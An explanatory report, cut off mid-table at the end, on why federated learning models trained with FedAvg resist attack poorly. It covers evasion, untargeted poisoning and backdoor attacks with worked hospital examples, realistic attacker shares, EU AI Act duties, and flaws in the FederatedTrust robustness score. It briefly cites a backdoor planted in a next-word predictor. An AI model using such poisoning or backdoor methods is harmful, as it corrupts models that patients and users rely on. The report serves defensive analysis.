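# Low robustness in federated learning models not built to resist attack

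## Federated learning and the attacks on it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate participants. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines all the updates into a new shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" among the early uses, along with proposals from medicine and finance, where organisations often cannot share their records directly. *Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2025) scored two federated training plans for an imaginary company and found both low in robustness, because neither was built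 to resist attack. Both plans used FedAvg, the standard training procedure, and most attacks are easiest to understand as interference with one of its steps.

### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced FedAvg, short for "federated averaging". Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

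1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends those clients the current parameters, $w_t$, and a training program.
3. Each selected client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into batches and, for each batch, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A client with 500 images, batches of 50 and five passes over its data takes 50 such steps, and ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
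4. The server collects the results and combines them by a formula, the aggregation rule.
5. The server installs the combined result as the new shared model, and the next round starts from there.

FedAvg's aggregation rule is an average weighted by each client's amount of data:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients that trained in this round, and $n_{S_t}$ is the number of examples they hold between them. (The original pseudo-code prints the sum over all clients, but only the selected ones have a new model to contribute.) Since the weights add up to 1, the server can work from the updates alone and reach the same result:

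$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w_{t+1}^{k}-w_t$$

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this second form for the round, which makes it easy to replace the average with another aggregation rule.

For example, three hospitals might together train a classifier to label chest scans "tumour" or "clear". They hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, so their updates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their updates to one parameter are +0.02, +0.01 and −0.04, the shared parameter changes by 0.012 + 0.003 − 0.004 = +0.011. Training a real network repeats this sum for every parameter, and there may be millions.

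Averaging neural networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters. When both models started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 gives every client that common starting point.

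### Many devices or a few organisations

There are two main kinds of federation, and an attacker's chances of success differ considerably between them. In a cross-device federation, the clients are a few thousand to billions of phones, watches or sensors, and the server samples only a tiny fraction of them in each round. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round as typical, with 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part at most once, and 5% or more of the devices in a round are likely to drop out.

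In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. Khan and colleagues put the number at up to 100, with every client taking part in every round. That figure reflects common practice rather than a hard limit. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes federations with as few as two organisations, but more often dozens or hundreds.

An attacker who controls one phone among thousands may get only one chance to influence the shared model. An attacker inside one of three hospitals gets a chance in every round, carries a sizeable weight in the average, and can adjust the attack after seeing how the model responded. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that one malicious client may be insignificant in a federation of many phones but have enormous impact in a federation of a few institutions. Each federation needs its own estimate of the share of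 clients an attacker can plausibly control.

### Data that differ from client to client

Most theory of distributed training assumes that each client's data is a random sample of the whole, or IID ("independent and identically distributed"). Federated data rarely fits this assumption. A cancer centre sees far more tumours than a general clinic, two hospitals may own different scanners, and one may hold ten times as many scans as the other. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts these differences into label, feature and quantity skew. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID when the error a client measures on its own data could be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error on everyone's data.

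Federated learning can take many more rounds when clients hold different kinds of data. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" tested this by sorting the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by label and dividing them among 100 clients, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. With five local passes per round and batches of ten, a small convolutional network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 on shuffled data.

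Skewed data also helps an attacker, because a harmful update stands out less when honest clients already send very different ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that adversaries can exploit skewed updates to manipulate the shared model.

Since few public datasets come divided among real clients, researchers usually take an ordinary dataset and split it artificially. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose outcomes are themselves sets of proportions:

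$$q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

In this formula $p$ is the class mix of the whole population, $q$ is the mix that one client receives, and $\alpha$ (alpha) controls how much $q$ differs from $p$. Each client's mix approaches the population's as alpha grows, and narrows to a single class as alpha approaches zero. Hsu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 image dataset (ten classes of small photographs) among 100 clients at eight values of alpha. With five clients per round and one local pass, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% at the skewed end, against 86% for ordinary centralised training. Some of that loss came from the optimiser, since accuracy stayed above 75% when the server added part of the previous rounds' updates to each new one.

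The same alpha can represent different degrees of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply alpha by the class proportions, which for ten equal classes are 0.1 each. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies it by a vector of ones and treats alpha = 0.5 as severe skew. With ten equal classes, 0.5 under the second convention produces the same distribution as 5 under the first. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a third variant, which divides each class among the clients instead of drawing a mix of classes for each client. In its example, five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of one class. Each class is divided by a new draw, so the clients also end up with different amounts of data.

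Nguyen and colleagues add that a split with one fixed alpha mostly changes the label proportions. It leaves out much of what real federations contain, such as many very small clients and clients that come and go, so it can make accuracy and stability look better than they would be in use. Splitting by actual hospital, user or writer is more realistic, but harder to control and to compare between papers.

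### Evasion, untargeted poisoning and backdoors

The three attacks below all make the model give wrong answers. Other attacks try to extract private data from the updates or the finished model. This report discusses those privacy attacks later, and only where a defence against one kind of attack interferes with a defence against the other.

In an **evasion attack**, the attacker alters an input before the trained model classifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker doesn't need to take part in the federation, but knowing the model's parameters helps a great deal. The attacker can then calculate which change to each pixel would raise the model's error, make a small change in that direction, and repeat. Avent and colleagues note that such attacks can frequently reduce the accuracy of normally trained models to zero on standard image benchmarks. They add that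 federated training makes the parameters easier to get, because clients receive them in step 2 of every round. An outsider without the parameters can still send the model many queries, or practise on a substitute model trained on similar data.

In the hospital federation, an applicant for life insurance might tamper with the file of a scan that shows a tumour so that the classifier returns "clear", even though the image looks unchanged to a radiologist. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, a study of Parkinson's disease prediction, warns that even small changes to an input can cause potentially fatal diagnostic errors.

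**Untargeted poisoning** is an attack during training that lowers the model's overall accuracy. The attacker needs to control at least one client, or the data that a client trains on. An attacker who fully controls a client can send any update, while one who controls only the data can change labels or images, which the training program then turns into an update. Khan and colleagues regard the data-only attacker as much weaker. Avent and colleagues explain that false data always results in an altered update, but nobody has established which altered updates an attacker could produce through false data. The literature often calls a malicious client "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a machine that may send arbitrary output.

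*OptiGradTrust* (2025) tests a defence on data including brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, using several simple versions of the attack. The malicious clients multiply their updates by ten, reverse their sign, add random noise, or train on data with half the labels randomly changed. In the three-hospital example, suppose an intruder on the third hospital's training machine multiplies its update of −0.04 by ten. The shared parameter then moves by 0.012 + 0.003 − 0.04, or −0.025, instead of +0.011. The smallest hospital, with a tenth of the data, has reversed the direction of training for that parameter, and all three hospitals receive the damaged model. Developers of real clinical systems also test for poisoning. Boiano, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *A Secure and Trustworthy Federated Learning Platform as a Service Model*, included it in their evaluation of TRUSTroke, a federated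 platform for stroke care in European clinical centres.

A **backdoor** is a poisoning attack that leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker usually needs some control over a client during training and a way to get the trigger into later inputs. For example, a malicious hospital could add a small white square to the corner of some tumour scans, label them "clear" and train on them alongside its honest data. The finished classifier would handle ordinary scans well but label any tumour scan with the white square "clear". The trigger can also occur naturally, in which case nobody has to alter the later inputs. Avent and colleagues describe a model that learns to classify every green car as a bird.

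Khan and colleagues call backdoors much weaker than untargeted poisoning because they affect only some inputs. Avent and colleagues, however, observe that backdoors may need fewer malicious clients and that defences against untargeted attacks often fail to stop them. These concerns probably matter more for a hospital, because the first routine check on clean scans reveals a general fall in accuracy but not a backdoor.

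The term "targeted attack" regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. In work on poisoning, it means an attack that affects chosen inputs, and many authors use it as a synonym for a backdoor. In work on adversarial examples, it means an attack that aims for one particular wrong answer rather than any error.

### Perturbation budgets and the two measures

An evasion attack with no limits would prove little, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the tumour scan with a healthy one. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the most common form the budget applies to each pixel value separately. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does most damage within a budget $b$:

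$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le b\ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error. Ordinary image files record each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each of these numbers by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, and a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

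The 8/255 figure comes from work on photographs, where a change of that size is hard to notice. Many medical scanners record 4,096 levels of brightness, and 8/255 of that range is about 128 levels. Whether a change of that size is visible depends on how the radiologist's screen displays the scan. The budget also applies only to evasion attacks. A poisoned update can be of any size, and a backdoor trigger can be as conspicuous as the attacker chooses.

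Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated evasion attack. Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 test scans right, and 310 of those remain right after an attack with a budget of 8/255. Its ordinary accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 31%. Robust accuracy can only be interpreted alongside the attack and its budget, because a weak attack would have left it much higher. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a generally more accurate model will almost always score better on adversarial inputs too, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better resistance to attack or just higher general accuracy.

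Attack success rate, the usual measure for backdoors, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the wanted result. If the hospitals stamp the white square on 200 tumour scans and the classifier returns "clear" for 188 of them, the rate is 94%. The test should use only scans that the model classifies correctly without the square; otherwise its ordinary mistakes count as the attacker's successes. Because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, the rate is most informative alongside ordinary accuracy, and *FoggyTrust* (2026) reports both for a targeted attack. Untargeted poisoning needs no special measure because the damage is the fall in ordinary accuracy.

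### What counts as robustness

From here on, robustness means resistance to these three attacks. Many authors use the word more broadly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's ability to remain unaffected by threats and adverse conditions or to recover from them, and counts structural causes of poor performance as well as malicious ones. Other authors extend the term to cover dropouts, noisy data and differences between clients.

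The broader usage has some justification. Avent and colleagues expect accidental failures, such as a bug that inverts the pixels on one client, to be less damaging than attacks but possibly more common. A corrupted update can do harm whether or not anyone intended it, so techniques built for the worst case can also help with accidents. Techniques that handle accidents may not stop attacks, however, because an attacker looks for exactly the change that random noise is unlikely to produce. This difference matters when interpreting the low scores that Feng and colleagues reported. Their robustness category covers the reliability of participants' hardware and software as well as resilience to attack, so a plan could gain points there while its model remained just as easy to fool.

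## Deciding which attackers the model must withstand

A threat model is a written description of the attacker a system must withstand. Any claim that a federated model is robust needs one, because the same training procedure may withstand one compromised phone in a thousand but fail against one compromised hospital in ten. The threat model also determines which defences are worth their drawbacks and which attacks later tests must include.

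### Writing a threat model

For a federation, the description should answer five questions:

1. What does the attacker want: lower accuracy everywhere, a wrong answer on particular inputs, or a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears?
2. What can the attacker change: the inputs to the finished model, the training data on a client, or the updates themselves?
3. What does the attacker know about the model, the aggregation rule and the other clients' data?
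4. What share of the clients does the attacker control, and how often do those clients take part?
5. Is the server honest?

Access matters because false data can alter training only within limits. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. False data cannot make training produce any other value, but an attacker who has broken into the device can replace the gradient with any number.

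Attackers with more access to a device tend to know more about the model. Someone who has broken into a phone sees the shared model's parameters whenever the server selects that phone, and can write a new harmful update each time. Someone who can only falsify the phone's data cannot see the model and has to prepare the false data in advance. Shejwalkar and colleagues list eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing, and argue that only these two matter in practice.

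Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, since a defence that depends on keeping the rule secret fails once it leaks. By default, Khan and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees the honest clients' updates. That suits a worst-case test, but a real attacker is unlikely to see every honest client's update. A more realistic attacker knows only the data on the compromised clients and uses it to estimate what honest updates look like.

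A server can combine the updates correctly and still try to extract private data from them, so the threat model should specify separately whether the server is trusted to combine updates and whether it is trusted with private data. If the attacker runs the server, no aggregation rule will help, because the attacker can install any parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that insiders are best placed to control a tenth or more of an app's clients, and that they could probably control the server as well.

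If ten hospitals train a model together, one entry in their threat model might describe an intruder on one hospital's training machine who wants the model to label tumour scans with a certain mark "clear". The intruder can rewrite that hospital's updates in every round and knows the aggregation rule and the current parameters, but cannot see other hospitals' data or access the server. A separate entry would describe a patient who tampers with a scan after training.

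AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), provides a common vocabulary for such entries. For models that classify or predict, it sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to degrade the model for its users (availability), produce particular wrong answers (integrity) or extract information (privacy). Federated learning appears mainly under the capability "model control", because a malicious update changes the shared parameters directly. NIST describes model poisoning as most common in federated learning and supply chains, while data poisoning can affect any kind of training. None of the six listed capabilities specifies how many clients the attacker controls, so an operator has to add that figure.

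### What share of malicious clients is realistic

Khan and colleagues describe a 20% share of malicious clients as a common benchmark. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that leading attack papers assumed up to 25%, and defence papers up to 50%. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be about 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such numbers far out of reach. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and take full control of them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one through a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much control could instead steal logins or commit bank fraud. The researchers estimate that an attacker could in practice use at most 0.1% of clients to supply false data and 0.01% to send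 false updates. They base these limits on earlier surveys and discussions among practitioners, not on counts of real intrusions.

They then tested untargeted poisoning at these shares on three tasks: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records). In the data attacks, malicious clients trained on large numbers of wrongly labelled examples. In the strongest update attacks, they trained the shared model in reverse, so that its error rose, and multiplied the result by an enormous factor. Accuracy under plain averaging, with no defence, was as follows:

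| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

False data had little effect, but false updates caused losses of 4 to 10 percentage points, which is not negligible. The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere reports losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates.

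The results for false updates depend heavily on how rarely the server sampled a malicious client. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, one comes up about once in 200 rounds when the server samples 50 clients per round, and about once in 400 when it samples 25. Under plain averaging, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the first such client stops all further learning. But they measured the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so the last column probably shows how far training got before a malicious client was first sampled. The measure is defensible, since an operator who notices the collapse can return to an earlier model, but it doesn't show that plain averaging withstands the attack.

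The results with a defence are more convincing. The simplest defence was norm bounding, in which the server shrinks any update above a set size. It kept the loss to 1 point or less on all three tasks at the realistic shares, and mostly below 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Over a long run of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, the loss was still under 5 points. Limiting the number of examples each client may contribute also worked well against false data. A large phone service therefore has a very good reason to limit the size of updates and little reason to use a complicated defence against untargeted poisoning.

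### A million phones and ten hospitals

Suppose that a federation has a million phones, that an attacker controls 1,000 of them (0.1%), and that the server samples 1,000 phones per round. The expected number of malicious updates in a round is

$$1{,}000\times 0.001=1$$

The actual number of malicious updates varies from round to round. The chance that a round has none is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of rounds contain at least one. In a training run of 1,000 rounds, there is only about an 8% chance that any round will contain seven or more.

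If all the phones hold equal amounts of data, each malicious update has a weight of one thousandth. This small weight gives almost no protection under plain averaging, because the attacker can multiply the update by 1,000 to cancel it out. Once the server limits the size of updates, a single phone can barely move the model, and the attacker's influence depends mainly on the share of clients they control.

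Even if 0.01% of phones were compromised, a service that samples 1,000 phones per round would select a malicious one about every ten rounds, far more often than in the experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that sampling more clients per round strengthens false updates under plain averaging. Their results for undefended models therefore shouldn't reassure such a service.

If an attacker controls one of ten hospitals that all train in every round, one update in ten is malicious, and there are no clean rounds in which the model can recover. The attacker's share is a hundred times as large as in the phone example. It could be larger under FedAvg, since a hospital with 40% of the scans has 40% of the weight. Two compromised hospitals would match the 20% benchmark, so testing at that level is reasonable for a small federation even though it makes little sense for Gboard.

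Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that false updates from an organisation are not a practical threat, because an attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there for a long time, or a member would have to risk breach of contract and criminal liability. They did not test this kind of attack, but they did simulate false data from individual customers or patients, which had no effect even under plain averaging. In their example of a concentrated attack, all the false data went to one of 50 organisations, a much smaller share than one hospital in ten.

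Contracts and good IT departments make an attack less likely, but they don't reduce the damage if one succeeds. A ten-hospital federation should probably plan for one compromised member unless it has strong evidence that all ten are secure.

### Fake clients

The low ceilings also depend on keeping fake clients out, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a production service already does. They argue that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. Each operator has to find out whether the assumption holds for its own service. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) cites MPAF, a 2022 attack that poisons the model through fake clients.

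To reach a share $s$ of a federation with $N$ honest clients, an attacker has to add

$$F=\frac{sN}{1-s}$$

fake ones. With a million honest phones, a share of 0.1% takes about 1,000 fakes and a share of 10% takes about 111,000. If the server's checks force the attacker to use real phones at $25 each, the hardware costs about $25,000 or $2.8 million. If the server accepts simulated phones, most of that cost disappears.

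Controlling a given percentage of the phones also costs more in a larger service. Adding enough real phones to make up 0.1% of a billion-phone federation would cost about $25 million, a thousand times as much as in the million-phone example. A ceiling on the attacker's share that is sensible for Gboard may therefore be too low for a smaller app.

### Attacks that need only one or a few clients

NIST agrees that attacks on overall accuracy usually require a large percentage of the clients. Backdoors and other attacks on chosen inputs can succeed with far fewer. Reviewing earlier work, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack in which a single malicious client made the model misclassify one chosen example every time, and another that planted a backdoor in a next-word predictor with over 90% success. Both attacks were on models trained with plain averaging. They add that simple label flipping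 can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an unprotected model. The reassuring results above therefore don't extend to backdoors.

NIST notes that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, though they last longer when the attacker places them in the parameters that the model uses least. This fading helps a phone service, where a particular phone rarely returns, but not the hospitals, because the compromised hospital takes part in every round.

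Evasion requires even less access to training. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, accept that much poisoning research assumes too many malicious clients, and argue that evasion is the more practical attack. Their attacker is a single current or former client who knows only the task, its own data and its own copy of the model. The attacker:

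1. joins the federation and trains as normal;
2. makes adversarial examples that fool the local copy, where the server can't observe the work;
3. passes those examples to other clients, whose models often make the same mistakes.

This attack works regardless of how many clients are in the federation, so a low share of malicious clients is no protection. Xiong and colleagues also tested it and found that it severely affected undefended models. Their argument about access is persuasive, since one ordinary phone can be enough to obtain a copy of the model. However, the attacker still has to feed the altered input to the victim's model, and a former client's copy may become less useful as training continues. Their analysis also suggests that the attack transfers less well the more the victim's data differ from the attacker's.

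Records of real attacks give some support for prioritizing evasion. NIST reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Many of the people involved wore masks or used deepfakes. These methods are cruder than calculating a small change to each pixel, but the attackers had a clear financial motive. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice. The cases it documents involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-detection service VirusTotal, and it describes none of them as federated.

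A small number of known cases of attack is weak evidence of safety, especially because a slight loss of accuracy is hard to notice. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, still regard poisoning as a substantial threat and describe a continuing "cat-and-mouse" contest between new attacks and new defences.

### What the EU AI Act requires

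Some operators will also have legal duties. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning. The article describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.

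This description of model poisoning fits federated learning badly, because clients produce their updates during training, so the updates are not pre-trained components. The general duty of resilience probably covers an intruder who sends false updates from a hospital's machine. It is less clear whether the duty covers a dishonest hospital, because a member of the federation may not count as an unauthorised third party.

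Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or share of malicious clients that a model must withstand. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards that will fill in the detail. Until those standards exist, an operator can use a written threat model to explain why its measures are appropriate.

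The requirements do not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law, must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the previous date for Annex III systems and lists medical devices among the Annex I products. A high-risk tumour classifier built into a medical device would therefore normally have to comply from August 2028.

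Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered by the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendment did not change the list of attacks, as the later copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

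## Computing the robustness score

Scoring tools turn a federation's settings and test results into numbers, so an operator can compare training plans quickly. In *FederatedTrust*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) proposed such a tool and built a prototype. Feng and colleagues later extended it to produce the low scores they reported for two training plans. The robustness score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It does not depend on any threat model, and only one of the four measurements behind it concerns attacks.

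### From metrics to a total

FederatedTrust measures individual properties of a federation, called metrics, and combines them in stages. Related metrics make up a notion, and related notions make up a pillar. The six pillars are privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation (how the operator manages clients and combines their models). The calculation has five steps:

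1. Collect the inputs. They come from the trained model, the settings of the training software, statistics that the clients report, and a FactSheet, in which the operator records facts about the project.
2. Convert each metric to a number from 0 to 1.
3. Average the metrics within each notion.
4. Average the notions within each pillar.
5. Average the six pillars to get the total trust score.

These are plain averages by default, but the operator can give some metrics, notions or pillars more weight. The prototype works with FederatedScope, a software framework for federated learning, and computes 20 of the more than 30 metrics in the proposal. For robustness it computes four out of ten:

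| Notion | Metric | What it measures | In the prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attacks | Poisoning defence | Whether the federation filters or limits harmful updates | No |
| Resilience to attacks | Empirical robustness | How the model fares under an actual attack | No |
| Resilience to attacks | Certified robustness | The smallest input change that alters a prediction, estimated with CLEVER | Yes |
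| System-level robustness | Testing coverage | How thoroughly developers have tested the software | No |
| System-level robustness | System reliability | Errors, timeouts and dropouts | No |
| Algorithm-level robustness | Performance | Accuracy on test data | Yes |
| Algorithm-level robustness | Personalisation | Whether the federation adapts the model to each client | Yes |
| Client and data reliability | Federation scale | Number of clients | Yes |
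| Client and data reliability | Client reputation | Each client's record of reliable updates | No |
| Client and data reliability | Data quality | Whether each client's training improves the shared model | No |

Accuracy needs no conversion, since it already lies between 0 and 1. Personalisation scores 1 if the FactSheet lists any personalisation technique and 0 if it lists none. In one such technique, all clients share most of a neural network but each keeps its own final layers. The number of clients scores 0 at ten clients and gains 0.2 for every tenfold increase, reaching 1 at a million.

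### How CLEVER works

CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". It estimates how far an input must move before the classifier's answer changes, without running a particular attack. The reasoning is similar to working out a hiker's minimum distance from the sea. If the hiker stands 200 metres above sea level and the ground never drops more than 1 metre for every 2 metres walked, the sea is at least 400 metres away.

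For a classifier, the height is the margin $g_j(x)$, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class $j$. The answer can change to $j$ only when this margin falls to zero. Let $L_j$ be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a distance $R$ of the input $x$. (Mathematicians call it a local Lipschitz constant.) Then no change shorter than

$$\beta(x)=\min_{j}\;\min\!\left(\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\;R\right)$$

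can alter the prediction. If a scan's "tumour" score exceeds its "clear" score by 2, and the steepest slope nearby is 5, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.4, provided that $R$ is at least that large.

Finding the true steepest slope of a large neural network is usually impractical, so CLEVER estimates it from a sample:

1. Choose random points within distance $R$ of the input, in batches.
2. Calculate the slope of the margin at each point and keep the steepest one in each batch.
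3. Fit an extreme-value distribution, a type of curve that statisticians use for record highs and lows, to these maxima. The upper end of the curve serves as the estimate of $L_j$.
4. Divide the margin by that estimate, and repeat for the other rival classes.

Averaging the results over a number of test inputs gives a score for the whole model.

The result would be a guarantee if CLEVER used the true value of $L_j$, but it uses an estimate. The random points may all miss a small region where the margin drops sharply, and the fitted curve may not correct for this. If the estimate in the example were 4 instead of 5, CLEVER would give a safe distance of 0.5, and an attack with a change of 0.45 might still succeed. FederatedTrust lists CLEVER under "certified robustness", which is misleading because a certificate requires a proof that covers every point in the region.

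### Gradient masking

In 2018, the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow showed that gradient masking can lead CLEVER to overestimate how much an attacker needs to change an input. Gradient masking occurs when a model's slopes are close to zero or otherwise uninformative, even though a small change to the input can still flip the answer. It often defeats attacks that follow the slope, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER does not solve the problem it was meant to solve.

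A simple case is a classifier that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before processing the image. Nearly everywhere, a tiny change in a pixel disappears in the rounding, so the slope is zero. The output changes only in jumps at the boundaries between levels. Random points almost never land exactly on a boundary, so CLEVER measures a slope of zero and returns its maximum value, $R$. An attacker may still be able to change the answer by pushing a few pixels across a boundary.

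Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded the same year with an extension for such models. It replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes, which makes the slopes informative again. This works well when the evaluator knows which part of the model hides the slopes and can find a suitable replacement. It doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, and the result is still an estimate.

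A change to the model could therefore raise FederatedTrust's CLEVER metric without making the model any harder to fool. An ordinary network trained with FedAvg has no rounding step, so deliberate masking is unlikely in an undefended model. The risk grows once an operator adds defences and uses the score to choose between them.

### From a distance to a mark

FederatedTrust converts CLEVER to a mark by dividing the range from 0 to 4.0 into steps of 0.2, each worth 0.05. A CLEVER score of 0.8 earns 0.2, for example, and a score of 4.0 earns full marks. (The published marks do not follow this scale exactly. Three of them, 0.48, 0.19 and 0.05, match 10/21, 4/21 and 1/21, so the program may use 21 equal steps instead of 20.)

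The table that defines the scale does not specify how to measure distance, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If an attacker changes each of $d$ pixels by the same amount $b$, the length is

$$\sqrt{d}\times b$$

The images in FEMNIST, the dataset of handwritten characters used in the first three FederatedTrust experiments, are 28 by 28 pixels. A change of 8/255 to every pixel, the common budget for photographs, has a length of 28 × 8/255, or about 0.88. Full marks would require a length of 4.0, equivalent to about 36/255 on every pixel. But on a medical scan of 512 by 512 pixels, a length of 4.0 is only about 2/255 per pixel. The scan classifier could therefore earn full marks for withstanding a far smaller change per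 pixel than the one that earns a FEMNIST model about 0.2.

The same scale also applies to data that are not images, where a distance of 4.0 may mean something different. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they based their scoring ranges on other studies and did not fully evaluate whether the ranges suit other systems. CLEVER marks are probably usable for comparing two models on the same data with the same settings, but they are a poor basis for comparing a handwriting classifier with a tumour classifier.

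### A worked example

Experiment 2 of the FederatedTrust study trained a network on FEMNIST with 50 clients. Its CLEVER metric was 0.19, corresponding to a CLEVER score of roughly 0.8, and its accuracy was 0.93. It used no personalisation, and its client count earned 0.2. The published robustness score is the plain average of these four numbers:

$$\frac{0.19+0.93+0+0.2}{4}=0.33$$

But the study describes a different calculation, which averages the metrics within each notion first. Accuracy and personalisation belong to the same notion, so they should count as one item:

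$$\frac{1}{3}\left(0.19+\frac{0.93+0}{2}+0.2\right)\approx 0.29$$

The journal version, by Sánchez Sánchez et al. (2024), has the same figures and description. Experiment 3 confirms that the discrepancy is more than a rounding error. Its published score is 0.35, but averaging by notion could have given it at most 0.32, even with perfect accuracy.

Adjustable weights may explain the difference. *Designing and Implementing an Advanced Algorithm to Measure the Trustworthiness Level* (Zumtaugwald, 2023), a master's thesis that extended the prototype, describes weighted averages whose weights are stored in a configuration file. If that file gave the algorithm-level notion twice the weight of each of the others, the result would equal the average of all four metrics. Reproducing a score therefore requires the configuration file as well as the metrics.

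The choice of average also affects which improvements pay off most. Starting from Experiment 2, changing one metric at a time gives these scores:

| Change to Experiment 2 | Average of all four metrics | Average by notion |
|---|---|---|
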